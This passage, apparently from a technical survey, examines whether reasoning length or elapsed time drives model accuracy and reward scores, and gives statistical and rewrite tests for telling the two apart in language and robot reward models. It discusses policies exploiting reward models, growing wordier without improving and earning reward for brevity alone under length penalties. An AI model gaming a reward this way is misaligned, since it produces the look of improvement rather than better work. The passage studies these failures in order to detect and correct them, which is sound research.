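| Token limit | Accuracy | Answers that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 95% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 67% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 33% |
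| 64,000 | 78.8% | 7% |

Part of this improvement came from the model having enough tokens to finish. To measure that part, the researchers made it answer when it reached the limit. At 4,000 tokens, this raised accuracy by only 8.9 points, so most of the gain up to 64,000 tokens came from the additional reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forcing an answer raised accuracy by 56.2 points. The model had often done enough reasoning to answer by then, although guessing also helps on a multiple-choice test.

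Returns diminish sooner on easier problems. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) made a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 stop or continue at set lengths. Its AIME accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. On another maths benchmark, the best length was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest. The flattening is better supported than the decline, which amounts to about half a problem out of 60. The paper also counts answers that changed from right to wrong, but those counts would imply a much larger drop than the one measured, so they don't settle whether the decline is real.

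A higher token limit makes no difference if the model doesn't use it. In *ReasonLab* (2026), turning on reasoning for multiple-choice questions raised one GPT-5 model's accuracy by 12.7 points. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added at most 2.1 points across four model families, but at a middle setting the models used only 7–20% of the tokens allowed.

Comparing naturally long and short answers is less reliable, because hard problems tend to produce answers that are longer and more often wrong. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was right 93% of the time at its best length and 44% of the time in its longest tenth of answers, but much of that gap could be because the longest answers were to harder problems.

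Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed most of this confounding by pairing answers from the same model to the same question. Both answers followed the same plan, but one was at least 1.5 times as long. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answers were 0.5 percentage points less accurate, which is practically no difference. In a group of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, the longer answers were 1.9 points more accurate. Among pairs where only one answer was right, the extra text was more likely to contain checks when the longer answer was the right one, while restating and elaborating made no difference.

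This comparison leaves out one of the main ways more reasoning could help, by allowing a model to abandon a bad plan and try another. But *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that failed attempts influence the reasoning that follows, and that deleting them from the text substantially improves accuracy.

### Training runs that control length

Evidence about a fixed model does not show how training it to give longer or shorter answers would affect accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares training runs that differed only in how strongly they discouraged length. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. One model scored 24.7% on AIME when its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% at more than 12,000 tokens with no length control. For a smaller model, training without length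 control matched or slightly beat the best controlled run.

When Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was right more often for the models that wrote longer answers. But those models' individual answers also varied more, which made any single attempt less dependable and eventually outweighed the gain. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) recommends dividing the tokens among several separate attempts and taking a majority vote.

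In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), rewarding length directly made the model's answers much longer, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

A strict length limit during training can make short answers look better than they are. When Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with an 8,000-token limit, its accuracy at that limit rose by 42.4 points. But when given 64,000 tokens, the trained model was 24.6 points less accurate than the original, and wrote about 6,200 tokens on average instead of 27,300. Someone watching only the training log would have seen accuracy improve as answers got shorter, and might have concluded that long reasoning was wasteful. The same reversal appeared in all 18 of their main runs, which covered three models, two limits per model and three random seeds.

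Repeatedly adding "Wait" to the reasoning of the version trained with a 4,000-token limit made it continue but did not restore its lost accuracy. Its AIME score at 64,000 tokens stayed the same. But this added fewer than 3,000 tokens per answer, so the model still wrote much less than the untrained one. The test suggests that training changed how the model reasons as well as when it stops, but it cannot show what a much longer continuation would have achieved.

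### What a training log can establish

Length and accuracy both change slowly, so a log with hundreds of entries may provide only as much evidence as a few independent observations. If each measure has a correlation of 0.95 between one checkpoint and the next, 300 checkpoints count as about 15 independent observations by the calculation in *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022). A more cautious formula, which *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) applies to measurements of chatbot conversations, gives about 8.

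Both figures assume that the series fluctuate around stable levels. R1-Zero's accuracy and length mostly climbed, so we can learn little more from the log than that both went up. Smoothing makes neighbouring points even more alike. Fatemi and colleagues plotted accuracy and length as 50-step averages, so the agreement between their curves is weaker evidence than the number of steps suggests. The pattern also recurred across three sets of problems and two algorithms, which is more persuasive.

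In *SortedRL* (2026), length and performance rose together over the whole run, but performance tended to improve during short stretches when length was falling. This does not prove that shorter answers caused the improvements, because the method groups answers by length during training and long answers are more likely to hit the length limit. A batch of hard questions can also make answers both longer and less accurate, so checkpoints are easier to compare on a fixed set of questions.

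Other logs show that accuracy can improve without longer answers. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which trained a medical search agent, answers became steadily shorter as the reward rose. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports that answers became shorter during training, and suggests that this may help models finish within the token limit.

Testing saved checkpoints at several token limits would separate the effect of better reasoning from that of longer answers. If a late checkpoint beats an early one when both write the same amount, length cannot explain the difference. Testing at only one limit can also rank two models in the wrong order. With 3,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO averaged 51.4% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 28.5% for a model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With 8,000 tokens, the distilled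 model reached 54.7%.

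## Which tests show that a score follows time or length?

A score may correlate with time or length because it responds to them directly, or because good work takes longer and thorough answers use more words. Statistics on existing scores are easy to compute and can rule out some explanations, but telling these two explanations apart usually requires changing only the time or only the length and scoring again.

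### Baselines that ignore the content

The first test is to run the evaluation on a predictor that has no access to the content. For a robot this is the time-only control, and for written answers it is a token count. If the results don't show that the learned score beats this baseline, they give no evidence that the score responds to the task. As earlier sections showed, the time-only control gets a perfect VOC, and a reward for length alone trained policies about as well as learned rewards did.

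Another useful test is to measure how well time predicts progress in the training data. Zhang and An (2026) did this in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* for two simulated tasks in which a robot repeats a movement a set number of times and then presses a button. At each time step, they guessed that the robot had completed the number of repetitions most common at that time in other demonstrations. The guess was right 89% of the time on one task and 80% on the other, about twice as often as always guessing the most common count overall. On regular demonstrations from two real-robot datasets, it was right more than 92% of the time.

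These figures show that a shortcut is available, but not that a model uses it. A model that beats the baseline may still depend on time for part of its score.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The next test removes differences between prompts by subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length from those of its answers, then correlating what remains. The null hypothesis is that reward and length are unrelated within prompts. A permutation test checks this by shuffling the lengths among the answers to each prompt many times and counting how often the shuffled correlation is at least as large as the real one. If the count is low, chance and differences between prompts are unlikely to explain the correlation, but the reward may still be following quality, because the longer answers to a prompt may also be the better ones.

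Stratification can show whether a score measures anything besides length, but not whether length affects the score. The test sorts answers into narrow bands of length and checks how often, within each band, the score ranks the answer that people judged better above the other. If the score has learned only length, this should happen about half the time. But a reward model that judged quality perfectly and then added a large bonus for length would pass easily, because length hardly varies within a band.

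For robots, the equivalent test compares attempts at the same elapsed time. If one robot has stacked three blocks after 20 seconds and another has stacked none, a score that tracks only time will be the same for both.

### Why partial correlation can mislead

Partial correlation is a common way to hold quality fixed without rewriting anything. If $s$ is the score, $\ell$ is length and $m$ is a human rating of quality, the partial correlation of score and length is

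$$r_{s\ell\cdot m} = \frac{r_{s\ell} - r_{sm}\,r_{\ell m}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sm}^2)(1-r_{\ell m}^2)}}$$

The null hypothesis is that this equals zero. The test works if the ratings capture everything about quality that is related to length, but ratings are usually too noisy for that.

Suppose a reward model measures quality perfectly and gives no bonus for length. True quality correlates at 0.7 with length and at 0.7 with the human ratings, and the errors in the ratings are random. The ratings then correlate at 0.49 with length, and the partial correlation between reward and length, controlling for the ratings, is 0.57. This looks like a strong length bias, although there is none. Collecting more answers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. Averaging several ratings of each answer would bring it closer to zero by reducing the noise in the ratings.

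Controlling for length can make a good reward model look weak. If longer answers are better because they include steps that shorter ones leave out, holding length fixed removes much of the difference in quality.

Adding more judges does not solve this. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, consider a panel of language models whose scores for an answer are

$$x = uq + vc$$

Let $q$ be the answer's quality and $c$ an irrelevant feature such as length. Let $u$ and $v$ list how strongly each judge responds to $q$ and $c$, respectively. If $q$ and $c$ are independent with the same normal distribution, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and of equal size, then rotating $u$ and $v$ together leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. Even with unlimited scores, nobody could tell from the judges' agreement which direction represents quality.

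An edit that changes $c$ but not $q$ resolves this, because the change in the scores then depends only on $v$. Shin and Sala used such edits to reduce the panel's sensitivity to features like formatting and verbosity. Their method beat the other ways of combining judges on 11 of 12 datasets. On Yelp reviews, its average error was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative. They also used labelled examples to choose the edits and settings, so the gains did not come from the edits alone.

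### A ten-step episode

Within a single robot episode, the simplest check is to look at changes instead of levels. Suppose a robot has to stack four blocks:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Blocks in place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Change in blocks | – | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
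| Change in time | – | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

At time 5, the robot knocks down three of its four blocks. A score that only reports the time still correlates with the number of blocks at about 0.55, which could pass for a moderately good progress estimate. The first differences show that the score doesn't track progress, because it rises by the same amount at every step, even when the blocks fall and during the stall that follows. Since these differences don't vary, their correlation with the changes in the number of blocks is undefined.

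A score that is only partly a clock is harder to catch. Take the average of the fraction of time elapsed and the fraction of blocks in place. This score rises by 0.18 when the robot adds a block and falls by 0.32 when the stack collapses. Its changes correlate perfectly with the changes in blocks, because the clock adds the same amount to each of them. But the score also rises by 0.06 when nothing happens. To detect this, fit

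$$\Delta p_t = a + b\,\Delta s_t + e_t$$

where $\Delta p_t$ is the change in the score and $\Delta s_t$ is the change in the task state. The coefficient $b$ measures the response to the task, and $a$ is how much the score rises per step when the task state stays the same. The null hypothesis for a progress score is $a = 0$. In this example $a$ is 1/18, which adds up to half of the full scale over nine steps.

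A positive $a$ may also reflect real work that the annotations leave out, such as reaching for the next block, so it is best to estimate $a$ from stretches in which the robot achieves nothing. Differencing also magnifies noise, and comparing single frames will miss the score's response if it comes a frame late. Changes over about a second are more reliable.

A single fall in one episode is weak evidence, so the test needs many episodes. Frames from the same episode are not independent, so 100 episodes of 30 frames should count as 100 observations, not 3,000. Resampling whole episodes when calculating the uncertainty accounts for this.

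### Tests for long training logs

A training log is a single long record, so there are no separate episodes to resample. The first check is a test of the null hypothesis that a regression's errors are independent of each other. *Cointegration and spurious regression* (Cook, 2022) regresses one simulated random walk of 280 points on another. The regression gives a t-statistic of −13.6 and an $R^2$ of 0.40, although the series are unrelated. The Durbin–Watson statistic is 0.065, which implies a correlation of about 0.97 between successive errors. That is enough reason to disregard the t-statistic, but it doesn't show whether the series are related.

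If both series fluctuate around stable levels, one can test the null hypothesis that they are uncorrelated by using the effective sample size in place of the number of observations. The effective sample size follows from the earlier formula for the variance of a correlation. In the earlier example, 300 checkpoints counted as only about 15 observations, so a correlation must exceed about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.11 for 300 independent observations.

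A *block bootstrap* serves the same purpose without a formula for the persistence. The analyst cuts the log into blocks of consecutive entries, draws blocks at random with replacement until they make up a log of the original length, and recalculates the correlation. The analyst repeats this many times and checks whether the middle 95% of the results includes zero, the value under the null hypothesis. Each block must be long enough for correlations between neighbouring entries to fade, and the log must contain many blocks. Neither condition holds for a series that trends throughout, so the block bootstrap and the effective sample size both fail for such a series.

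For series that wander, the standard approach is to test for unit roots and then for cointegration. A unit-root test has the null hypothesis that a series is a random walk. If neither series rejects it, regress one on the other and test whether the errors $\hat w_t$ are also a random walk. In the simplest form of the test, one fits

$$\Delta \hat w_t = \rho\, \hat w_{t-1} + e_t$$

The null hypothesis is $\rho = 0$, meaning that the gap has no tendency to revert and the series are not cointegrated. For Cook's two random walks, the p-values were 0.63 with one series on the left of the regression and 0.90 with the other, so the test found no evidence of a relation. For quarterly house prices in the north of England and the area around London from 1973 to 2022, the p-values were 0.015 and 0.018, which is evidence that the two keep returning to a stable relation.

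These tests suit a log with hundreds or thousands of entries, in which answer length and accuracy may drift for a long time. Accuracy must stay between 0 and 1, so a random walk only approximates it, and the approximation works best when accuracy is far from both limits. Even then, cointegration does not show that longer answers cause better results.

Tests for a random walk are a poor choice for a 30-frame episode, mainly because that is too few frames to distinguish a random walk from a series that returns slowly to its average. If the true persistence is 0.9, the standard error of its estimate is roughly $\sqrt{(1-0.9^2)/30}$, or 0.08. The test statistic would typically be around −1.3, but rejecting a random walk requires about −3. With 1,000 observations, the statistic would be around −7, which is enough to reject it.

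A progress score also has to stay between 0 and 1, so it cannot drift indefinitely whatever the robot does, and a rejection may show only that the score is bounded. In a successful demonstration, progress and elapsed time both rise from 0 to 1, often close to a straight line. The gap between them is then stable, so a cointegration test could indicate a lasting relation between task progress and elapsed time.

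### Why circular shifts fail when both series trend

Another popular test shifts one series in time and moves the values that fall off the end back to the start. If the real correlation is larger than nearly all the shifted ones, the test rejects the null hypothesis that the series are unrelated. The test is reasonable for series that fluctuate around a stable level. When a series trends, each shift creates a sudden drop where the old end meets the old beginning, which destroys the correlation.

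For two straight rising lines, shifting one by a fraction $f$ of the episode gives a correlation of approximately

$$1 - 6f(1-f)$$

If two scores both rise in a straight line and one is shifted in time, with the frames pushed off the end wrapping around to the start, their correlation is 1 with no shift and −0.5 with a shift of half the episode. The correlation is always highest with no shift, so with 30 frames the unshifted version ranks first out of 30. That gives a p-value of 0.03 for any two rising lines, whether or not they are related.

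A better comparison keeps the trend over time. It stretches the task states from other episodes of the same task to the length of the scored episode, then checks whether the score follows the task states of its own episode more closely than those of the others. This resembles the use of pseudo-sessions in neuroscience. If all the episodes succeed in the same way, though, their task states will be nearly identical, and even a good score will fail the test.

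### Rewriting an answer at a different length

All of these tests analyse scores without changing the inputs. An intervention changes the length or the time, so it can show what the score responds to. For written answers, the intervention is to score a long and a short version with the same content, as Fein and colleagues did with maths answers. The null hypothesis is that the average difference between the two scores is zero.

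In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores follow length in a standard reward model and in one trained with an extra signal for how well an answer matches the prompt. A language model lengthened each answer without changing its content, then shortened the longer version. It also wrote a long version that drifted off topic.

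| | Longer vs. re-shortened | On topic vs. off topic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 9 billion parameters | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| Corrected model, 9 billion parameters | 48.0% | 64.2% |
| Standard model, 2 billion parameters | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Corrected model, 2 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.4% |

Lu and colleagues call these figures "accuracy" without defining the term. In the first column, it appears to mean the share of pairs in which the shorter version scored higher. On that reading, the larger standard model scored the longer version higher about 75% of the time, and the corrected model did so 52% of the time. If the definition were reversed, the standard model would favour short answers, but the corrected models would still be close to neutral. In the second column, a higher figure seems to mean that the on-topic version won more often, and the results show that the corrected models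 still distinguish between answers by whether they are on topic.

### Does a rewrite change only the length?

A language model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show this in *RATE* with film reviews full of typos. One review began with a vowel and scored −7.6. They asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing only the first two scores would wrongly suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that start with a vowel.

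Their solution is to rewrite twice and compare the two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original. For an answer $y$ that starts out long, the estimated effect of length is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, \text{short}), \text{long})\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, \text{short})\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward for an answer to the prompt $x$, and $\text{Re}$ is the rewriting step. Corrected typos and machine polish now affect both versions and cancel out.

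Reber and colleagues tested the estimates on a model that classifies whether a review is positive, a judgment that should hardly depend on length. They selected reviews so that the positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. As this correlation increased, the plain difference in scores between long and short reviews grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. The single-rewrite estimate started near zero but became more negative.

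On real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than the plain comparison did. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. This is a fair criticism of studies that only correlate reward with length, but two findings give reason to doubt that naive evaluation explains most of the bias. Policies become much wordier when trained on learned rewards, which does not depend on how anyone estimates the bias. Lu and colleagues also compared two rewrites with each other, and their standard models still appeared to favour the longer one.

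The double rewrite also rests on two assumptions that are questionable for length. The first is that lengthening and shortening an answer cause the same unwanted changes. But a model asked to expand an answer may add enthusiasm or examples, while a model asked to shorten one may drop details. In an example from Lu and colleagues about the Kardashians, the shortened answer omits the spin-offs of their television show. The second is that the unwanted changes add the same amount to the reward whatever the answer's length.

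*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing each targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of them, and paraphrasing one sentence instead changed it in 14.1%. The difference was not significant, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender. The method can detect real effects, since it found gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

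For reward models, the null hypothesis is that lengthening an answer changes its score no more than paraphrasing it does. Comparing scores is better than counting how often the preferred answer changes, because a score can change a lot without affecting the ranking.

Length has a further advantage, which is that one can change it in either direction. Rewrite some answers to be longer and others to be shorter, and fit

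$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the score and $d_i$ is +1 for a longer rewrite and −1 for a shorter one. If the reward model simply likes polished text, both kinds of rewrite will raise the score, and with equal numbers of each the two effects cancel. A consistent preference for length moves the scores in opposite directions, so it shows up in $\beta$. Lost or added content can still affect $\beta$, and someone has to check for it.

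Automatic checks can catch careless rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects a rewrite if it shares less than 55% of its tokens with the original, or 75% for code, and requires rewrites of maths and code to keep every number. A rewrite that only removed the word "not" would still pass. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two language models rate from 1 to 10 how well an edit changed only its target. One of the two also wrote the edits, so it may rate them too highly. Reber and colleagues accept that judging a rewrite is ultimately subjective, so it is worth having people read a sample of the pairs.

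### Pausing, repeating and reversing an episode

With an episode, one can change the timing without changing the task. The right response depends on what the score is meant to estimate.

| Change | Progress score | Seconds to completion | Expected future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot pauses, then carries on | Stays level | Same after the pause as before it | Stays level, but may fall if a real deadline is closer |
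| The video repeats frames, but no time has passed | Stays level | Stays level | Stays level |
| The video plays twice as fast | Same in the same task state | Halves, if measured in playback time | Same, or higher if speed affects the reward |
| The robot undoes a step | Falls | Rises | Falls, unless the policy reliably recovers at little cost |

In each case, the null hypothesis is that the score responds as listed in the table. The tests should cover both the estimate and any reward calculated from it. *TimeRewarder* (Liu et al.) describes a reward of $V(o_t) - \gamma V(o_{t+1})$, where $V(o_t)$ is the remaining distance to the goal, estimated from the robot's observation $o_t$. If a paused robot is 20 steps from the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, it receives a reward of 0.2 per step, even though $V$ correctly stays at 20.

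Zhang and An's experiments are a good template for the pause test, although they studied policies that remember past frames, not reward models. In the simulated counting tasks described earlier, they made the robot stop twice for five seconds. Successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 on one task and from 44 to 10 on the other. In nearly every failure, the robot pressed the button too early, as if the paused time had counted as progress.

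The pause might also have disturbed the robot in some other way, so they repeated the test while keeping the paused frames out of the policy's memory. Success returned to within three episodes of normal, which shows that the fault was in the memory. The equivalent test for a reward model is to score the video with the pause and with the pause cut out. If the scores after the pause differ, and the target doesn't depend on time, the model is counting the pause.

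A pause is easy to recognise because the image doesn't change, so a model could pass the pause test and still fail when the robot moves without achieving anything. Zhang and An therefore also had the robot roll its wrist back and forth. For one policy, whose memory kept only the parts of images that had changed, pauses reduced successes from 39 to 30, and wrist movements reduced them to 21.

One test changed the apparent playback speed by altering only the time stamps on the frames in memory. When time appeared to run 1.5 times as fast, successes fell from 47 to 18, and in every failure the robot pressed too early. When time appeared to run at half speed, the robot made extra repetitions. The type of error depended on whether time appeared to run faster or slower, which a general disruption of the robot's behavior would not explain.

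A model that receives no time stamps can still track time through the number of frames it sees. Changing the clock did not affect a policy trained without time stamps, but pauses still cut its successes to 21 and 14 out of 50. Its memory held 32 frames spaced evenly through the episode, so a long pause filled more of it. Inserting repeated frames without any pause also reduced its success, and inserting more frames reduced it further.

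Adding pauses to the training data didn't fix the fault either, and it made the policy worse at counting when there were no pauses. Removing uneventful stretches from the memory recovered at least half of the lost successes. All the tests used simulation and scripted pauses. Two runs under the same conditions could differ by 8 episodes out of 50, so Zhang and An treat differences below about 10 episodes with caution.

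Reversal tests check whether a score falls when work is undone. In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) play a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous recording, so time keeps advancing while the task goes back to the start. Their *Cycle-VOC* measure averages two rank correlations, one with rising progress in the first half and one with falling progress in the second. A score that only follows elapsed time gets +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which averages to zero. They also calculate *Memory-VOC*, which is ordinary VOC on tasks with repeated actions, where the same scene appears at different stages and the model has to remember what it has seen.

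| | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-only control | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

TOPReward's results imply a correlation of roughly −0.4 in the reversed half, so its estimates tended to rise while the work was being undone. Robometer, by contrast, responds well to reversal but hardly follows progress when similar scenes recur. A high Memory-VOC alone is weak evidence that a model follows the task, because an estimate that only tracks elapsed time gets a perfect score. A good model should therefore do well on both tests.

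Recent general-purpose models have improved at this. In *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), GPT-5.2 had a VOC of 0.90 on one set of forward videos and only 0.16 when the videos ran backwards. The two studies use different videos and reversal methods, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A reversed test video, like the rewound training videos described earlier, can look unlike a real mistake. A model could react to the strange motion instead of the lost progress, so the result is worth confirming with real mistakes. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,156 real-robot episodes in which annotators marked the frames where errors occurred. Of the 418 marked errors, 400 come from a task of scanning and storing medicine bottles.

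These labels show when an error happened, but not how much progress the robot lost. Wang and colleagues use a formula to set the size of each drop in progress, and within each stage they make progress rise steadily with time between errors. The error labels are therefore more useful than the calculated progress values for testing whether a score follows time.

*RoboValue* also includes real recordings that begin with the same kind of failure, after which the robot ignores the error, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. The score should fall at the failure, and it should not rise overall afterwards if the robot ignores the error. If the robot attempts a correction, the score should rise during the attempt, then keep rising if it works and fall if it doesn't. A model gets credit for a recording only if its score moves in the right direction at every stage. A score that only rises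 with time would get 0%, and guessing up or down independently at each stage would get about 17%. GPT-6.1 Sol got 33%, and the best model, a version of Robo-Dopamine given one demonstration of each task, got 39%. Even models that recognise reversed videos well often misjudge real recoveries.

A score that passes these tests on existing answers or videos may still be unreliable on the outputs of a policy trained against it.

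| Symptom | Test | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A progress score has a high VOC | Play the video forwards, then backwards | If the score keeps rising on the way back, it follows time |
| A score follows the task but also rises during stalls | Regress its changes on changes in the task state | A positive $a$ during real stalls means that part of the score is a clock |
| A score rises while the robot waits or fidgets | Score the episode with and without that stretch | If later scores differ, the model counts time; this may be correct if there is a deadline |
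| Longer answers to the same prompt score higher | Rewrite answers in both directions and compare with paraphrases | Opposite changes in score point to length, if the content stayed the same |
| Reward correlates with length after controlling for ratings | Improve the ratings or rewrite the answers | The correlation may come from noise in the ratings |
| Length and accuracy drift together in a training log | Check the errors, test for cointegration and repeat the run | A relation that does not recur was probably chance |

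## What happens when length is taken out of a language model's reward?

The simplest correction fits a straight line that predicts reward from length, then subtracts it. This can remove too much. Suppose quality $q$ and length $L$ each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.5 because thorough answers tend to be longer. A reward model measures quality perfectly but adds half a point for each standard deviation of length:

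$$r = q + 0.5L$$

Regressing $r$ on $L$ gives a slope of 1. Half of that slope is the bonus for length, and the other half reflects the better content of longer answers. Subtracting the line removes both:

$$r - L = q - 0.5L$$

The new reward *overcorrects*. It is uncorrelated with length, but between two equally good answers it favours the shorter one by as much as the old reward favoured the longer one. If an extra explanation raises quality by 0.4 and length by one standard deviation, the corrected reward falls by 0.1, so training would discourage the explanation.

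In this example, the correction also lowers the reward's correlation with $q$ from 0.94 to 0.87. If the bonus were $w$ instead of 0.5, the slope would be $w + 0.5$, and subtracting the line would still leave $q - 0.5L$, so even a reward model with no length bias would penalise length after the correction. The correlation with quality improves only if $w$ is above 1, meaning that the original model gave length more weight than quality.

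The right amount to subtract is $w$. Estimating $w$ requires answers that differ in length but not in quality, which rewrite tests are meant to provide.

### Length-controlled evaluation

Evaluations need a correction too, because the language models that judge answers often favour long ones. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, has GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In the length-controlled version, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choices:

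$$P(\text{model } m \text{ beats baseline } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ measures how much stronger the model is overall than the baseline. $\Delta\ell$ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference in length counts little more than a large one. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, which can affect the two models differently. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

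This regression has the same weakness as the straight line. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more useful information, $\phi$ captures some of that advantage, and setting the term to zero removes that part. Lamparth and colleagues also note that the length-controlled win rate still shifts when a model's answers get longer or shorter, so a small change in it may not reflect a change in quality.

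In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) avoided the regression by training many policies with different settings and plotting each one's score against its average length. One method beats another if it scores higher at the same length. This needs far more training runs but doesn't require a model of how length affects the judge.

### Length penalties

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ for every token, so the reward becomes $r - \alpha\ell$. In the earlier calculation, a bonus of $w$ points per token raised a policy's average length by $ws^2/\beta$, where $s^2$ was the variance of the starting policy's answer lengths. With the penalty, the change is $(w-\alpha)s^2/\beta$. Average length stays the same if $\alpha$ equals $w$ and falls if $\alpha$ is larger. Park and colleagues' correction for DPO similarly subtracts a length penalty from the implicit reward.

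In practice, nobody knows $w$. Chen and colleagues also point out that the relation between reward and length changes as the policy's answers change. They found that a penalty improved the trade-off between score and length, but their own method improved it more. Keeping the policy closer to its starting point also limited length but lowered the scores.

A length penalty also gives the policy a way to earn reward without doing the task. If every answer in a GRPO group is equally bad, the advantages are normally all zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Adding a penalty gives the shortest answer a positive advantage just for being short. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that answers quickly got shorter and task performance got worse at every penalty strength they tried.

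More selective penalties can also lower accuracy. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained with plain GRPO scored 41.0% on the 2024 AIME, and one trained with a 4,000-token cut-off scored 32.5%. Another method penalised correct answers that were long for their group. It kept AIME accuracy at about 41%, but accuracy on an easier set of maths problems was 76.0% or 60.5%, depending on the penalty's strength, compared with 87.2% for plain GRPO.

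### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Li and colleagues' alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers in its group. An answer with zero reward still gets zero however short it is, so brevity alone no longer brings any reward. Each answer is compared with other answers to the same prompt, so a hard question that needs long answers does not incur a larger penalty.

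With $\alpha = 0.33$, the value in the main experiments, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Li and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by looking for the strongest setting at which a top-scoring answer of average length would almost never get a negative advantage. Rewards must also never be negative, because shrinking a negative reward would favour the longer answer. In the chat experiments, they passed the difference between each answer's score and a reference answer's through a logistic function to make training more stable, which also keeps the reward positive.

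Two Qwen3 models were trained on chat prompts with rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. Each table cell gives the benchmark score, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B with GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
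| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B with GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B with GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's answers. GR³ produced a slightly bigger improvement with almost no change in length, so the extra text was not necessary for the gain. During training, answers grew, then shrank as performance levelled off.

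GR³ also worked when the reward was for correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with GR³ scored 60.1% on the 2024 AIME with about 7,900 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1% and 11,100 tokens when trained with GRPO. On one coding benchmark, it scored 41.6 against GRPO's 42.4 but used about a third fewer tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that GR³ can beat GRPO because shorter answers concentrate the reward on the steps that matter, which is plausible, but the benchmark scores don't test that explanation.

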